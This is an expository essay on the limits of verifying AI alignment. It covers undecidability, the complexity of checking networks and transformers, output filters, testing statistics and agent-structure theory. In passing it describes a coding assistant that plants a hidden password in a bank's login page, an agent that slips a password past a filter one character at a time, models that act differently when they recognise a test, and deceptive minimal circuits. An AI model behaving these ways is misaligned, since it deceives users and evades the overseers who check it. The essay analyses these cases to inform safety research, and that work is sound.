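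Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly everything you might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on a program's outputs, and some programs have it while others don't, the property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure for checking whether a program has it always finishes with the right answer. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that it is undecidable whether a sufficiently general AI system would harm people, and whether anyone could contain it.

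These theorems assume that programs can use unlimited memory and time. A real computer has finitely many memory states, so without outside input it eventually stops or repeats itself forever. A single call to a bounded model always ends. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can certify alignment in general, but accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't cover models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

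A finite check can still be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule covers only a program's first T steps, a gatekeeper can always decide whether the program obeys it. But any gatekeeper that is never wrong must take nearly T steps on some programs, so in the worst case it can do little better than run the program and watch what happens.

### A complete check for finite inputs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe the complete check in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that someone has written a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if it isn't. The function has to reject at least one output, and it has to accept at least one output for every input.

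If every input is L bits long, there are 2^L inputs. The checker runs the model on each one and passes the input and output to J. If J returns 1 every time, the model's behaviour is aligned. The check can't detect the model's aims, because J receives only inputs and outputs.

For the toy model, whose developers never want three zeros in a row, J returns 0 if the input ends in 00 and the output is 0, and returns 1 otherwise. The checker can read the probabilities in each row directly, so it doesn't have to sample outputs until a bad one appears. It needs 14 checks, one per row. In the faulty version described earlier, the row for 100 fails.

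With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same method soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. The times below are for a machine that makes 10^12 checks a second.

| Tokens in the input | Possible inputs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 2.5 milliseconds |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^18 | 72 days |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10,000 years |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^27 years |

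Ten tokens make a short sentence, and checking every input of that length at a trillion inputs per second would take about 2 × 10^17 times the age of the universe. That speed is a generous assumption. A model of GPT-3's size performs roughly 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token, so the machine would need to perform 3.5 × 10^23 operations per second even if each input were only one token long.

Melo and colleagues state that their check is intractable, and they suggest that engineers aim for systems that would take something like 2^80 steps to examine, rather than 2^1,000,000. Treating 2^80 steps as tractable is optimistic, because they would take 38,000 years at 10^12 steps per second.

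They also say that checking a computer takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by a bigger one. This seems wrong for a single pass through a model. Besides the model and the judge function, the checker needs only enough memory to track which input it has reached, about 20 bytes for ten tokens. The checker could be almost the same size as the computer that runs the model, but it would need far more time.

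Skipping gibberish would help a little, though users could still type the inputs that were skipped. If each token has about five sensible continuations, as guessed earlier, there are about 10^11 meaningful ten-token inputs, and the machine could check them in a tenth of a second. Twenty tokens would take 11 days and thirty would take 300,000 years. The true figures are probably much higher, because the guess came from long texts and the opening of a text is harder to predict.

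### Filtering the outputs instead

Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to run the judge function J while the model is in use. The software runs J on each output and, if J returns 0, replaces the output with a stock one that J accepts. The filtered system then satisfies J on every input without anyone having to check the inputs in advance. This adds one run of J per output.

In the toy example, the filter would change any third consecutive zero to a 1, which makes the faulty row for 100 harmless. A filter can also enforce rules that the table can't, such as the ban on 10101. A filter that stores the last four digits can allow 1010 and block only a 1 that comes right after it.

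For a language model, the stock output might be a refusal, so a strict judge function makes the system less useful. The filter also has to recognise bad outputs quickly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering the outputs is intractable.

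Melo and colleagues point out that a loop can break the guarantee. In their example, a language model writes until it produces an end-of-text token. It may never do so, so developers cap the number of tokens. If an agent loop then calls the model repeatedly, the whole system may again run forever, and a judge function written for single outputs doesn't cover what the system does over many calls.

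The filter still works at every step of such a loop, so each output individually passes J. But an agent could send a stranger a password one character at a time without sending any message that J would reject. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues in which individually safe answers revealed harmful information when combined. To catch this, J would have to evaluate the whole history of the agent's actions.

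Melo and colleagues propose making the agent stop, for example with a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes its alignment decidable again, but the number of histories to check can be enormous. An agent that takes 100 steps and receives one of 1,000 possible web pages at each has 10^300 possible histories. Without a limit on steps or on external memory, the agent can be a universal computer, as Schuurmans showed, and Rice's theorem applies to it in full.

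### How hard it is to do better

Trying every input uses no information about the model's internals. A checker who also reads the parameters might find a method that takes far fewer than 2^L steps. Complexity theorists have proved several results about whether such a method could work for every network of a given kind.

The best-known hardness result concerns networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether such a network has an input that breaks a simple rule setting linear limits on the inputs and outputs. Once someone has found such an input, it is easy to check. But a polynomial-time method that always found one if it existed could also be used to solve every other problem whose answers are easy to check, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

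A few units are enough to show where the difficulty comes from. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, so it computes "x or y or z". Replacing x with 1 − x gives "not x". If a network computes m clauses of this kind, c₁ to c_m, one more unit can combine them:

ReLU(c₁ + … + c_m − (m − 1))

The network's output equals 1 only if every clause is true. Checking whether it can ever output 1 therefore means checking whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Finiteness doesn't make the problem easy, since the inputs here are already finite strings of bits.

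Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the same question for transformer encoders that read a text and accept or reject it. They ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. If the encoder accepts only texts that break a rule, this amounts to searching for a violation. The problem is undecidable for texts of unlimited length if the encoders can use an idealised form of attention and sufficiently detailed information about token positions. It stays undecidable if the precision of the encoder's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

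With a limit of n tokens, the problem becomes decidable, and its difficulty depends on how n is written. It is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as n tally marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose answers take up to exponential time to check. The results differ because theorists measure difficulty against the length of the problem's description. A window of 128,000 tokens takes 128,000 tally marks but only 17 binary digits, so work that is exponential in the number of digits may be only polynomial in the length of the window. For a model with a known window, the NP-complete result is more informative.

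*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger result for unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. Determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Determining whether two of them accept the same texts is just as hard.

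The proof uses transformers that check whether a text counts correctly in binary. With a four-bit counter, the text must list the numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with two more symbols after each, so the shortest accepted text has 96 symbols. With a 20-bit counter, it has about 23 million, although the transformer is only slightly larger. Stacking such counts in rows produces transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, while their size grows only polynomially in n. When n is 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols. A model with a fixed window never reads texts of that length, so the EXPSPACE result doesn't apply to it.

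| Type of network | Inputs | Finding out whether any input breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network (Katz and colleagues) | Within set limits | NP-complete |
| Encoder with idealised attention (Sälzer and colleagues) | Any length | Undecidable |
| The same | At most n tokens | NP-complete (n in unary) or NEXPTIME-complete (n in binary) |
| Encoder with fixed-precision arithmetic (Sälzer and colleagues) | Any length | Decidable, and at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME |
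| Unique-hard-attention transformer (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

Bergsträßer and colleagues' result also helps explain why a table is easier to inspect than the model it copies. Comparing two deterministic finite automata takes only polynomial time in their size, because an automaton lists its states and moves explicitly, much as a table lists its rows. But an automaton may have to be doubly exponentially larger than a transformer that accepts the same texts, so inspection can still take very long. The transformer is compact because it leaves the list implicit, so an inspector has to work it out. Premise 3 is therefore right that each entry of a table is easy to read, but this doesn't make the model easy to check.

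### Two broader impossibility claims

Agarwal concludes from the hardness results and a second argument that a checker can have any two of three properties but not all three, which the paper calls a trilemma. The properties are soundness (it never approves a misaligned system), completeness (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractability (it runs in polynomial time).

The second argument is that a tractable checker can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might give the same outputs on all of them. This argument fails for a bounded model if the checker tries every input, which is possible in principle. In practice the checker can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the argument is still relevant to testing from the outside. But it applies only if the checker learns about a system solely by querying it, and Agarwal's own definition gives the checker the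 whole system. In one of the paper's examples, a system outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a stored number θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so a checker could tell whether it is aligned by reading θ from the file.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search can settle the alignment of any one finite system, but argues that safety has to hold across all possible finite systems, because an AI that rewrites itself might become any of them. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no procedure can decide whether a logical statement is true of every finite structure. A calculation that ends has a finite record, so a procedure that could search all finite structures could also determine which calculations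 end, which is impossible.

That theorem requires structures of unlimited size. If an AI can rewrite itself only within a fixed amount of memory, it has finitely many possible successors, and a checker with enough time could examine all of them. Gumbau Mezquita is right that a certificate for one version doesn't cover the next, which is also true when developers retrain a model.

The paper also claims that even a single finite system can be too hard to check. It says that if P differs from PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory), some checks require at least exponential time. This doesn't follow, because a difference between the classes would rule out only polynomial-time methods. A method might take n^(log₂ n) steps, which is about 10^30 for n = 1,000, compared with 10^301 for 2^n.

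The hardness results that hold are all about the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every network in a class, and their proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles or giant counters. They don't show that any particular trained model is hard to check. For any single model, a very short program gives the right verdict, either one that always prints "aligned" or one that always prints "misaligned". The difficulty is finding out which is right. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the obstacles came mainly from programs designed to cause trouble. But random programs aren't much like language models either, so the simulations are only weak evidence about language models.

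Großmann replies that worst-case analysis is appropriate for a general guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. This argument is reasonable if an AI company is asking a regulator to trust a method for all future models, but much less so if the company only wants to know about the model it has just trained.

### Proofs shorter than the full list

An inspector can sometimes check many inputs in one step. Interval bound propagation, for example, takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain every resulting output. If the whole output range is acceptable, the network is safe for all those inputs.

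These ranges are often too wide. Suppose a network copies its input x into two units and outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0. But the method treats the two units separately, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives an output range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range at 0.5 narrows the output range to between −0.5 and 0.5, but takes two calculations instead of one. With enough splits, the inspector is again checking inputs nearly one at a time.

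Agarwal used interval propagation to check a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units. The output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of these inputs, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the full region, it guaranteed only that the output was at least 0.0002.

This mostly reflects the method, though Agarwal presents it as confirming the trilemma. Each ReLU unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear within each piece, so an exact check would take at most 529 easy calculations. The network had also reached only 95% accuracy in training, so it may really have broken the rule somewhere. Checking every piece doesn't work for large networks, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

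Understanding how a model works can shorten a proof much more. The toy's developers want its output to depend only on whether the last two digits are 00, so the oldest of the three digits shouldn't matter. If an inspector could show from the parameters that the oldest digit has no effect on the output, six checks would be enough: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The inspector couldn't show this for the faulty version, because it treats 100 differently from 000, and the failed proof would lead the inspector directly to the fault.

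The saving grows quickly with size. If only the last two tokens of a ten-token input mattered, an inspector would need about 2.5 × 10^9 checks instead of 10^47. Real language models use far more of their input than this, so the inspector would have to find subtler regularities, which usually hold only approximately. If the oldest digit had a slight effect instead of none, the proof would have to allow for it, and in a large network thousands of such allowances could make the bound useless. Shortening a proof therefore tends to weaken its conclusion, but a better understanding of the model allows proofs that are both shorter and stronger.

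Work on checking transformers is at an early stage. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that tools for checking simpler feed-forward networks have made substantial progress and are compared in annual competitions, but that checking transformers remains largely infeasible. They suggest looking for types of transformer that might be easier to check because they can't encode large counters. Sälzer and colleagues note that the existing methods for transformers are incomplete, so they can fail to certify a safe model.

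Another approach is to build systems that are easy to check from the start. Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that provably satisfy the judge function and combining them only in ways that preserve this property. For instance, a program that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3. If its last step is a function whose values always lie between 0 and 1, this can't happen, and nobody has to test the program on pictures to rule it out. Pérez-Acle observes that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly either. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and the list can leave out other harmless programs. It is still an open question how much of what a language model does could fit on such a list.

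### What random tests can show

Developers mostly test models on samples of inputs, and statistics tells us how much a clean result is worth. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after n clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

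3/n

Three million tests without a failure, for example, give an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. One failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the table, so random testing is feasible even for models with 10^640,000 possible inputs.

But a low failure rate may not be low enough. If people send a model a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day. To show that the model fails less than once a day on average, the developers would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

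The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. The coding assistant described earlier adds a secret password to one bank's login page. Suppose that one request in 100,000 comes from this bank. After 3,000 clean tests on typical requests, the developers can correctly conclude that fewer than one request in a thousand goes wrong. But there is a 97% chance that none of the tests involved the bank, whose code is compromised every time. An attacker who knows about a flaw can also send the same bad input repeatedly, which makes the failure rate 100%.

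Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, similarly concludes that when the space of tasks is large, a finite sample systematically misses rare situations where mistakes are very harmful. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the cases that matter most for safety. For the coding assistant, this might mean testing login pages for every bank on the client list. This approach works only if the developers can guess which cases are dangerous.

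Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a model can recognise a test, tests and ordinary use are different distributions, and the 3/n bound applies only to the tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research must provide evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent even under conditions the evaluation didn't include. Random testing can't provide that evidence by itself, but a complete check or a proof could.

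### The judge function

Exhaustive checks, filters, proofs and random tests all need a judge function, J, that returns the right verdicts. Melo and colleagues take J as given, but they acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. J takes one line to define for the toy, but for the coding assistant it would have to detect every kind of hidden weakness in a program, including ones that no security expert has thought of.

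People can't write out all the verdicts, because the list would be at least as long as the model's table. (A later section considers limiting a model to questions short enough for people to vet the answers.) So J has to be a program that generalises, and for most tasks it would probably be another trained model with errors of its own. If J wrongly approved the model's output on one in a million ten-token inputs, a complete check could pass a model with 10^41 bad entries. The developers could check J against a third model, but they would then need a reason to trust that model.

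People also disagree about how to define J. Großmann argues that human values conflict and change over time, perhaps partly because of AI. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that AI systems could follow principles chosen by a fair process, so that people wouldn't have to agree on values first. Großmann answers that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Narrow rules avoid much of this problem, and Großmann accepts that developers can sometimes state them explicitly, for instance by limiting an agent to approved actions.

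In some cases, no function of the input and output alone could give the right verdict. Großmann imagines an AI system helping a drug company improve how two proteins bind. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction. The same advice could now help someone make the pathogen more dangerous, so the verdict should change even though the question and answer have not. J could take facts about the world as a further input, but somebody would have to keep those facts up to date, and a model that passed a complete check last year might fail it today even though its table is the same.

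## Short programs and agent-like structure

According to premise 4, tighter bounds make a model easier to align. One of these bounds is the number of parameters, but a strict limit on parameters rules out the lookup table, which is about the longest program that produces a given behaviour. A small model that behaves just as well has to work out its answers by a shorter method. If the shortest methods involve modelling the world and planning, shrinking a model could make it more likely to have the goals that, according to premise 3, it lacks.

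### The agent structure problem

In 2019, the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He said he didn't know what either term should mean. As a first attempt, he suggested that an agent-like architecture has a goal and a model of the world, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a page that collects work on the question, also says that the structure usually involves some kind of search.

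Garrabrant didn't accept a giant lookup table that behaves like an agent as a direct counterexample, because finding such a table might require an agent-like search. His longer version of the claim allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program's history, for example if someone copied the table from an agent. One reader brought up the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time. The wasp may not search, but evolution arguably did, and Garrabrant wanted his definition to cover evolution. Counting a program's history makes the claim more plausible but less useful for alignment, because developers mainly need to know what is inside the program they are running.

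John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks only about the running system. He wants a proof that if a system reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process is a component that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan. It doesn't have to try every possible action. The search process and the world model must each be a separate module that exchanges information with the rest of the system only through a narrow channel. Proving only that the system behaves as if it had these modules would not be enough.

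Alex Flint objected in the comments that the modules needn't be separate. He described a program that repeatedly samples several possible models of the world, scores how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to the better fits. Flint argued that it should eventually reach the same plan as an agent with a stored world model, although an inspector would never find a single world model in its memory. He accepted that his program generally needs more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. If that were true, a limit on computation would favour the kind of structure Wentworth has in mind.

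### Removing tables with a limit on length

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sketches what a theorem might look like. At each step, an environment sends a policy a one-bit observation, and the policy updates its memory and replies with a one-bit action, which changes the environment. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, but Altair reserves the word "agent" for a policy with three parts: a world model, a planning module and a representation of what it values.

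The idea is to start with a large class of policies and filter it:

1. Run every policy π in every environment for t steps and give it an overall score, perf(π, t).
2. Discard the policies that score below r.
3. Discard the policies whose description is longer than n bits.

The policies that remain are

POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}

The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy could solve every one by keeping to the left wall, which takes no planning.

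Lookup tables can pass the second step because every policy that scores well has a table that scores equally well. The third step removes them because they grow too long. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so the toy model's table has 14 rows after three time steps and would have more than 10^30 after a hundred. If a table's behaviour can be compressed, a shorter policy might pass the third step, and its structure would come from the method of compression.

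For example, suppose a program directs a courier around a town with 10,000 junctions, each with four roads. Given the courier's position and destination, it returns the road to take. A table of all the answers has 10^8 entries of two bits each, or 25 megabytes. A map that lists each junction's four neighbours takes about 560,000 bits, or 70 kilobytes, and a standard search algorithm for finding routes adds little. A program limited to a million bits would have room for the map, which is a world model, and the search algorithm, but not for the table.

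This depends on the number of destinations. If the courier only goes to the post office, a table needs one entry per junction, or 20,000 bits, which is far shorter than the map. The table becomes longer than the map at about 30 destinations. So a limit on length favours a world model only when the program has to serve many goals.

Altair hopes for a result that covers all such cases. Let struct(π) measure how agent-like a policy's structure is, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, and let δ be the gap between the policy's score and the ideal score. The theorem would supply a function ε such that every policy left after filtering satisfies

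struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

with ε shrinking to zero as policies run for longer and get closer to the ideal score. (The post prints the limit with δ going to infinity. This seems to be a slip, since δ is a shortfall and should go to zero.) The limit on length can't be too strict either. If n is less than the length of the shortest agent, there may be no good policies left.

Altair says this is neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because he hasn't defined most of the quantities in it, including struct. He thinks some version is probably true, but he would find a disproof equally exciting. He also allows that some policies with no agent structure might perform perfectly in the limit.

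### What robustness proves about finite automata

Altair mentions that another way to exclude tables is to test policies in more and more situations until the tables run out of rows. Winter Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* turns this idea into a proof for policies that are finite automata.

Cross considers a sequence of finite environments, each containing all the earlier ones, with a finite set of goals for each. A policy's performance in an environment is its probability of success, summed over every combination of goal and starting state. The policy's robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger. At worst the sum stops growing, and at best it grows as fast as the number of combinations. The proof also works if the environment stays the same and only the set of goals grows.

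An automaton reads the goal, the starting state and everything that has happened so far as one string of symbols, and the automaton's final state determines the action. A lookup table policy lists actions for finitely many of these strings and takes a single default action for all the others.

For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, left and right, and each goal is a list of buttons to press in order. There are 2 + 4 + … + 2^n lists of up to n presses. The table below compares three policies.

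| Policy | Lists completed, up to 10 presses | Lists completed, up to 20 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 10 | 20 |
| Table for lists of up to 10 presses, otherwise press left | 2,046 | 2,056 |
| Press whatever the list says next | 2,046 | 2,097,150 |

Beyond 10 presses, the lookup table gains only one list for each extra press, the same as a policy that always presses left. Cross proves that this always happens. A finite table covers finitely many combinations of goal and starting state, so it can add only a fixed amount to the total. For every other combination, the policy takes its default action. So a lookup table policy is at most as robust as one that always takes its default action.

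It follows that a policy more robust than every such default policy isn't a lookup table. It must choose at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each. An automaton has finitely many states, so it can handle infinitely many inputs only by going round loops. A lookup table policy can make do with one loop, a final state that leads back to itself and gives the default action. The more robust policy must have at least two "classifying" cycles, which lead to different actions. (The two cycles can be parts of the same loop, as in an automaton that alternates between two states.)

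This result does infer structure from behaviour, but the structure is very simple. In the button example, Cross's framework lets us choose how to write the input, so we can put the next button on the list at the end of the string. An automaton with two states, one for each possible last symbol, can then complete every list. It has no world model, no plans and no representation of goals beyond the last symbol it read. Cross acknowledges that the result is far from agency and suggests extending it to Turing machines, or to environments that might require models or search.

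The theorem also doesn't apply to a single call to a bounded model, because with finitely many possible inputs, every policy is a lookup table policy by Cross's definition, however it works internally. The theorem sets no limit on the number of states in the automaton, so we can't infer from it whether the shortest robust policies are more agent-like than longer ones.

### World models in capable agents

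*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result closer to agency, since a world model is one of Altair's three parts. Their agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

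The theorem requires the environment to have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state of the environment, has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose at random. From the agent's choices alone, a procedure can then estimate the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

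√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a transition happens half the time and the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent reaches that rate on goals of depth 101, and at most 0.01 if it does so on goals of depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must make choices that reflect its environment accurately, as long as it does reasonably well on very long tasks.

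The procedure is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can press a left button and then see the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a right button and then see it open more than k times. When k is small, a competent robot presses the right button. As k increases, it switches to the left button at about k = 70, and this switching point shows how often the door opens. Repeating this for every transition gives a complete model of the environment.

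Task length is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action without revealing anything about these probabilities. They tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

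*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later relaxed several assumptions, covering agents that choose partly at random and perform well only on average. For example, if one side of a bet wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent whose success rate is 5% below the best possible can choose the wrong side at most 5.6% of the time. Nayebi also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment has to remember differences between past events that call for different bets. But the tasks determine what the agent must represent, so no theorem can show that it must make distinctions that don't affect how well it meets its goals.

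*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the reconstruction to agents that see only part of the environment, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals refer to the real states and set no deadline, such an agent can make the right first choice and then move at random until it has made enough attempts. It could achieve a goal without knowing it had done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the underlying environment.

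None of these reconstructions can distinguish an agent from its lookup table. Richens and colleagues' procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it recovers the same model from a table copied from the agent. They say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore fails Wentworth's test, under which behavioural equivalence doesn't count. He also rules out theories that assume the agent can see the whole state of the world. The result still counts against part of premise 3, because a table that matches a capable agent contains as much information about the world as the agent's policy does.

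### The smallest program and the fastest

Even if short programs tend to plan, the shortest one might still be safe if it does only what its developers want. The danger is an unwanted inner optimiser, a part of the program that searches for ways to achieve a goal its developers didn't choose. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task is always free of such optimisers.

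There is a simple reason to hope that the smallest circuit for a task won't contain a planner that does the task only because good performance helps it achieve some other goal. Some of the gates in such a circuit must compute that doing the task serves the planner's goal. If someone removed those gates and gave the planner the task directly, the circuit would be smaller, so the original can't have been the smallest.

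Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued that minimal circuits can nevertheless be deceptive. The simple argument above has at least one gap, because the task might take more gates to specify than the other goal. Suppose it takes 5,000 gates to specify what the developers want, 100 to specify the other goal, and another 1,000 to work out that good behaviour serves that other goal. The deceptive circuit is then 3,900 gates smaller. These numbers are invented, but the definition of a minimal circuit doesn't rule them out.

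A limit on circuit size restricts both length and running time, because each gate takes up space and runs only once. For ordinary programs, a shorter program can take longer to run. The courier's map and route-finder are much shorter than the full table, but the route-finder may have to examine thousands of junctions for each answer, while the table needs only one lookup. Which is preferred therefore depends on whether length or running time is penalised. With a limit on both, the best program might store the main routes and search only near the start and end of a journey.

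Penalising only length can favour strange programs. A few lines of code can try every possible program in order of length, test each one on the task and use the first that passes. This search takes an enormous amount of time, but a length penalty doesn't count running time. The developers would have inspected only those few lines, not the program the search selected, which might behave well on the tests because doing so serves some other goal. A limit on running time rules out this kind of search, but it also favours stored answers and quick rules, which may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

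The effect of limiting a language model's parameter count, N, depends on whether the model uses a chain of thought. Limiting N also limits the work in a single pass, much as limiting the number of gates does. But a chain of thought lets the total running time grow while N stays fixed, so limiting N becomes more like limiting program length, which, unlike limiting gates, leaves room for search.

### Limited resources and unchanged goals

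Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook chapter on table-driven agents, and Devika Subramanian developed the idea of bounded optimality, which describes the best a program can do on a particular machine. An ideal agent always takes the best possible action, but a real machine may not be able to work out what that is in time. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better on average. For a machine M, a class of environments E and a measure of success U, this is

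the program ℓ that maximises V(ℓ, M, E, U), among all programs that can run on M

where V is the average success of ℓ by the measure U.

Changing the machine can change which program is best. With plenty of time, the courier's best program finds the shortest route to the destination. With only a millisecond to answer, a program that keeps to the main roads may do better. The destination, which is part of U, is the same in both cases. U has to be chosen before we can determine which program is best.

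The same applies if U is harmful. If the courier is a burglar, a slower machine gives the burglar a worse route to the same house. With little enough memory or time, the program may not find the house. That makes it safer by reducing its capability, but does not bring its aims closer to those its developers intended. In the courier program, a destination takes 14 bits whether it is a hospital or a bank vault, so a limit on length does not favour either.

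Developers can't set U directly by training a model, either. They choose the training data and rewards, and several different goals may fit these equally well. Shrinking the model can change which of those goals it learns. A smaller size might rule out a complicated deceptive strategy or a complicated but accurate idea of what people want. We can't infer from bounded optimality which is more likely.

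### Compact programs without goals

A program can also be short without containing a planner. If the streets in the courier's town form a regular grid, a program can direct the courier east or west to the right street, then north or south to the destination. This rule takes a few hundred bits and needs no map. A million-bit limit would allow both this rule and the map with its route-finder. A ten-thousand-bit limit would allow only the rule, so tightening the limit in this town makes the program less agent-like.

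The rule fails if a river cuts through the grid. The programmer could add an exception for each blocked street, but with enough exceptions the map becomes the shorter option again. The shortest kind of program therefore depends on how regular the world is, as well as on how many goals the program has to serve.

*Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, by two researchers writing as habryka and dxu, discusses where this crossover might be. According to dxu, a program has something like a goal when the outcome is easier to describe than all the steps leading to it. In noughts and crosses, a few rules such as "complete a line if you can" are enough for perfect play, so search is unnecessary. In more complex environments, dxu expects search to beat rules unless it takes too much computation. Under a realistic limit on computation, the best program would probably combine the two, using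 rules to judge intermediate positions and search to reach good ones. In dxu's view, that combination is already goal-directed.

In the dialogue, which dates from the time of GPT-4, habryka says that language models had already surprised him. Five years earlier, he would have expected systems to need reasoning about outcomes long before they came close to solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Instead, models had become very capable through training mainly to predict the next token. This is consistent with a model being a large collection of shallow circuits, and it suggests that rules can produce more capability than many researchers expected.

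But predicting the next token may require some planning. As dxu points out, the network in the game-playing program AlphaZero outputs probabilities for only the next move in a single pass, but it learned them by imitating a search that looks many moves ahead. The network presumably learned to look ahead somewhat too. A language model trained on text by people who plan could learn something similar. And habryka worried that training models on the results of long tasks, instead of on single tokens, would quickly make them much more capable. Developers now do a good deal of this training. It rewards a model for whatever gets results over many steps, so the success of simple next-token prediction is weaker evidence about current models.

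A trained network is also unlikely to be the shortest or fastest program for its task, because training doesn't try every possible setting of the parameters. A large network may have room for a planner that training never finds, and a small one may learn a messy set of rules even if a neat planner would fit.

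## Restricting the number of parameters

We can't tell from theory alone whether a smaller model is safer. Several writers have proposed limiting the size or power of AI systems anyway, and researchers have since measured how models of many sizes misbehave.

### Three proposals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes "stunting" as one way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. His examples, according to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, are running the system on slow hardware, reducing its memory and restricting the data it can process. Bostrom classes stunting as capability control, which limits what a system can do, as distinct from methods for giving it the right goals. He doubts that developers could stunt a system enough to keep it from overcoming its handicaps without reducing it to ordinary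 "dumb" software. Restricting data may also fail, because a very intelligent system might infer a great deal about the world from facts about a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry.

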